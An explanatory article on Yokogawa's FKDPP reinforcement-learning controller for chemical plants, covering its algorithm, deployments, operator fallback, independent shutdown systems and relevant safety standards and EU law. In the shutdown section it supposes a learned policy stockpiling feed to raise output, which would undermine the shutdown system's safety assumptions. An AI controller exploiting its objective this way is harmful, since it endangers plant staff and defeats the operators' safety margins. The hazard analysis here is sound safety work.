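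A controller can run for a year without failing and still be prone to fairly frequent failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, 35 days without one are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 12 days, and a full year without one is consistent with one every four months. Yokogawa does not publish how often operators took over, how often the level left its permitted band of plus or minus 5%, or how often an interlock acted, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a failure rate.

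### How FKDPP learns

FKDPP builds on a method from *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010), which gives each action $a$ in each state $s$ a preference $\Psi(s,a)$. The policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\eta\Psi(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly it favours the preferred ones. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, writes the update as

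$$\Psi_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \Psi(s,a) + r + \gamma M(s^+) - M(s)$$

where $M(s)$ is the average preference in state $s$, weighted by those probabilities. The terms after $\Psi(s,a)$ estimate how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The program adds this estimate to the old preference instead of replacing it.

Suppose that on the heated reactor, opening the steam valve fully is 1 point worse than usual, and nine updates estimate this correctly. The tenth is badly wrong and estimates that it is 5 points better. A method that uses only its latest estimate would open the valve fully. Dynamic policy programming adds the estimates, which gives a preference of $-9 + 5 = -4$, so the policy still avoids doing so. *Dynamic Policy Programming* proves that the loss in performance depends on the average error over the updates, while the usual bounds for older methods depend on the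 size of the individual errors.

The rule also keeps each policy change small, as PPO's clipping does. With $\eta = 0.1$ and two equally likely actions, a spurious 5 points for one action raises its probability only from 50% to 62%.

The "kernel" in the name refers to how the program stores the preferences. It keeps a set of examples from training, each a state together with an action, and calculates the preference for a new pair $x$ as a weighted sum:

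$$\Psi(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n\,k(x, x_n)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar $x$ is to the stored example $x_n$. Cui uses a bell-shaped kernel. If its width is 2 °C and only temperature differs, an example from 80 °C keeps 88% of its weight at 81 °C and 0.03% at 88 °C. The program finds the weights $\alpha_n$ by solving a set of linear equations, whereas a neural network would need many small adjustments.

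To keep the set small, the program stores a new example only if the existing ones represent it poorly. With one example stored at 80 °C, the novelty score is $1 - 0.88^2$, or about 0.22, at 81 °C and almost exactly 1 at 88 °C. Far from every stored example, all the preferences are close to zero and the policy has almost no basis for choosing, so a plant could use a high novelty score to trigger a handover to the operators. Yokogawa's announcements do not mention such a check.

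Cui tested the kernel version, KDPP, on a simulated arm that had to reach a target. The two rival methods also used kernels but did not limit the change in policy:

| Joints in the arm | KDPP | Kernel least-squares policy iteration | Kernel least-squares policy evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| 10 | 88% | 20% | 8% |
| 40 | 77% | 22% | 2% |

The figures are the shares of training runs that succeeded. Keeping policy changes small made little difference on the easy task but a very large difference on the hard tasks, though almost a quarter of KDPP's runs with 40 joints failed. On a real robot hand, KDPP learned to unscrew a bottle cap in ten rounds of 500 samples each.

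KDPP has to compare every available action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as valves are added. Ten valves with five settings each have about 9.8 million combinations but only 50 single-valve settings. The "factorial" step splits up the action space to take advantage of this difference. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) combined the same idea with a faster approximation of the kernel. On a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, this version performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller, but tuning remained a burden. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) set out to reduce that burden with a method meant to keep improving even when its parameters are poorly tuned.

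### Does the case count as deep reinforcement learning?

None of these versions uses a neural network for the policy. Cui mentions a separate method, Deep Dynamic Policy Programming, by which a humanoid robot learned to flip soft objects from camera images, but there is no evidence that it was used on the column. In *Smart control, real impact* (2025), Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues from Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC contrast FKDPP with Deep Q-Networks, which they say need too many trials for a plant, and with "data-sensitive deep learning models". Their diagram of a newer workflow includes deep learning, apparently to build the simulator from two years of plant records.

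Yokkaichi is good evidence that a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator can set valves on a working column for a long time, but weak evidence that a deep network could do the same. FKDPP, the algorithm used there, still learns estimates from other estimates, but it changes its policy gradually and gets its weights from equations with a direct solution. Its developers chose this method partly to avoid the training instability of deep RL, so the column doesn't show that deep RL has overcome that instability.

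The policy isn't readable either. On the bottle-cap task, KDPP ended up with about 2,500 weighted examples. Engineers could list the stored examples that contributed most to a particular valve movement, which is more than a neural network offers directly, but they would still have to work out why those examples had large weights. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP but does not say what the explanation consists of.

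### From one column to a standard function

In February 2023, shortly before the formal adoption at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa began selling FKDPP for its edge controllers, which are small industrial computers near the equipment. The product is packaged software, with optional consulting and training (Yokogawa, 2023).

The next large step was at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several AI agents were controlling a gas treatment unit there. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), early measurements showed that the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs acidic gases) and about 5% less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still to come.

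Agents that are stable individually can also be unstable together. Suppose two agents each control a steam valve on the example reactor, without delay, and close it by 2.5 points per degree. With one agent running, an error is multiplied by $0.9 - 0.5 \times 2.5 = -0.35$ each minute and dies out. With both running, the factor is $0.9 - 0.5 \times 5 = -1.6$, and the temperature swings more and more widely. The agents at Fadhili are coordinated, which should help, but they need to be tested as a group.

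Since 19 November 2026, AI control has been a standard function of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main control system for whole plants. In the earlier setup that Donepudi and colleagues describe, the policy ran on a separate computer and exchanged data with the control system. In R7.02, the new version, the policy runs inside the controller that also executes the PID loops, and operators follow it from their usual screens. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but there seems to be no public count of the plants where a learned policy moves valves.

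R7.02 also shows how much weight each variable has in a result, but this display may not explain the controller. According to Le Fil IA, it belongs to a different function, AI Estimation, which runs on a separate station and estimates a concentration or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. This claim needs support from another source, because software writes Le Fil IA's articles and no person reads them before publication. The title of Yokogawa's release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), lists AI control and AI estimation separately, which is consistent with Le Fil IA's account but does not establish which function displays the weights.

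On the heated reactor, the display might show an operator that the estimated concentration of unreacted feed is high mainly because the jacket temperature has fallen. That helps the operator judge the estimate, but it does not explain why the controller closed the steam valve to 20% instead of 40%.

### Deep networks in cooling and power stations

Deep networks have a longer record in cooling. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a system that controls the cooling of Google data centres. Every five minutes, its networks predict how different settings would affect future energy use, and the system picks the best settings within the safety limits. DeepMind reported savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after some months, as it gathered more data. Choosing actions by predicting their effects is close to model predictive control with a learned model, so it is debatable how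 far this counts as reinforcement learning.

The safeguards resemble those at Yokkaichi, with some additions. The system discards actions when it has little confidence in its predictions. The local control system checks each instruction against limits the operators have set. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and ordinary rules then take over. DeepMind does not state in its description how often any of this happened.

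In 2022, DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane reported live tests of a reinforcement learning controller at two other sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. These figures, too, come from the developers. Control errors are also less dangerous in cooling than in chemical processing, because a warm building is a nuisance that backup chillers can correct, while a reactor can heat itself faster than a controller can cool it.

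DeepThermal is an offline deep RL system for coal-fired power stations. Its developers reported in 2021 that four large stations in China were using it to improve combustion. Their published tests used a more cautious arrangement, in which operators carried out its recommendations by hand, much as in the third stage at Yokkaichi. Such tests show that the advice can be good, but not how the network would behave if it controlled the burners directly.

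### Going back to the operators

Staff at Yokkaichi say that if things go wrong they can "simply stop the AI" and return to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant experienced people setting them by hand. The fallback therefore depends on the operators' current skill, and the better the controller works, the less they practise. In the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier, participants with AI recommendations had a poorer grasp of the plant's state than those without, even though they were still making the decisions themselves.

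An operator will usually stop the AI during a disturbance, and must then take over two valves from the positions the AI set. If the policy was drawing heavily on waste heat when the supply fell, both valves may need to move at once, and one of the staff remarked that a human cannot operate two valves at the same time. A plant can prepare by deciding in advance where the valves should move when the AI stops, and by having operators run the column by hand on a regular schedule.

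### What an independent shutdown system does

If the operators of the heated reactor respond too slowly, the independent shutdown system still cuts off the steam at 95 °C. It doesn't need to predict anything, unlike a safety filter, which usually runs alongside the policy and needs a model to predict the effect of each action. Engineers can test the shutdown system by sending a false 95 °C reading to its sensor input.

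The 95 °C steam cutoff gives only narrow protection. A reactor that swings between 80 °C and 89 °C will never trip it, even if every batch is spoiled. The cutoff also assumes that stopping the steam is enough. Suppose the designers chose 95 °C because operators never let much unreacted feed build up. A learned policy might learn to keep a large stock of feed because this raises output, while holding the reactor steady at 85 °C. If the temperature then reached 95 °C for some other reason, the reaction could keep heating itself with the steam off. Because a learned policy may do things "humans would never think of", as one of the Yokkaichi staff puts it, engineers have reason to repeat the hazard analysis before running it.

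The shutdown system also fails occasionally, so it matters how often the controller triggers it. Under IEC 61511, the international functional-safety standard for process plants, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At that rate, a shutdown system that fails on one demand in 100 would allow an accident about once in 1,100 years. If a learned policy drove the reactor to 95 °C every month, the same shutdown system would fail to prevent an accident about once every eight years.

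Showing at 95% confidence that a policy is as good as the standard assumes would take about 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure. In practice, plants rely on the independent system and count its activations. An unexpected rise in that count would be an early sign that the policy is unsafe.

### What standards and law require

Functional-safety standards mostly govern the shutdown system. IEC 61511 requires engineers to analyse hazards, to verify and regularly test the safety functions, and to review changes to the plant, such as replacing manual control of a valve with a learned policy, before making them. It does not require them to explain why a controller chose an action. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, advises against using AI to correct faults within safety functions at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. Keeping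 the policy outside the shutdown system mostly avoids this restriction.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as compressors more clearly than it covers a whole chemical plant. Under the regulation, control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and let people correct the machine at all times. Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions, which the operator keeps for a year. A machine-learning component that performs a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour needs an outside assessment. A policy that keeps learning on the machine plainly fits the term, but it is less clear whether a policy whose weights are frozen after training does.

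The EU's AI Act places the most requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must test these systems, give users enough information to interpret the output, and allow a person to override or stop them. According to Le Fil IA, the high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but the relevant list omits chemicals and refining. An amendment of July 2026 also excludes systems that only optimise or automate a process, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

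A butadiene column in Europe would therefore probably not belong to the first group, but it could belong to the second if the policy served as a safety component of regulated equipment, such as a pressure vessel. The classification may depend largely on whether the site's risk analysis covers failure of the policy alone or failure of both the policy and the shutdown system.

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance on the use of AI in operational technology in any industry. It recommends testing before deployment, human oversight and a safe fallback for when the AI fails.

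| | Explanation | Testing | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Not of the controller's decisions | Yes, of the safety functions, repeatedly | A manual way to trigger the shutdown, with some exceptions |
| Machinery Regulation | Records of safety-related decisions | Yes, by an outside body for some learned safety components | People must be able to correct the machine at all times |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Users must be able to interpret the output | Yes, before sale | Yes, including a way to stop the system |
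| CISA and partners | Treats a lack of explainability as a risk | Recommended | Recommended |

Nothing in the table names a method such as SHAP or a surrogate tree, or sets a minimum fidelity. The AI Act gives some people affected by an AI decision a right to an explanation, but that right exempts critical infrastructure and isn't meant for decisions such as valve movements. A plant could meet the Act's requirement for interpretable output with clear documentation, alarms and a display of the planned valve movement, but its engineers would find it much harder to do without the tests or the stop button.
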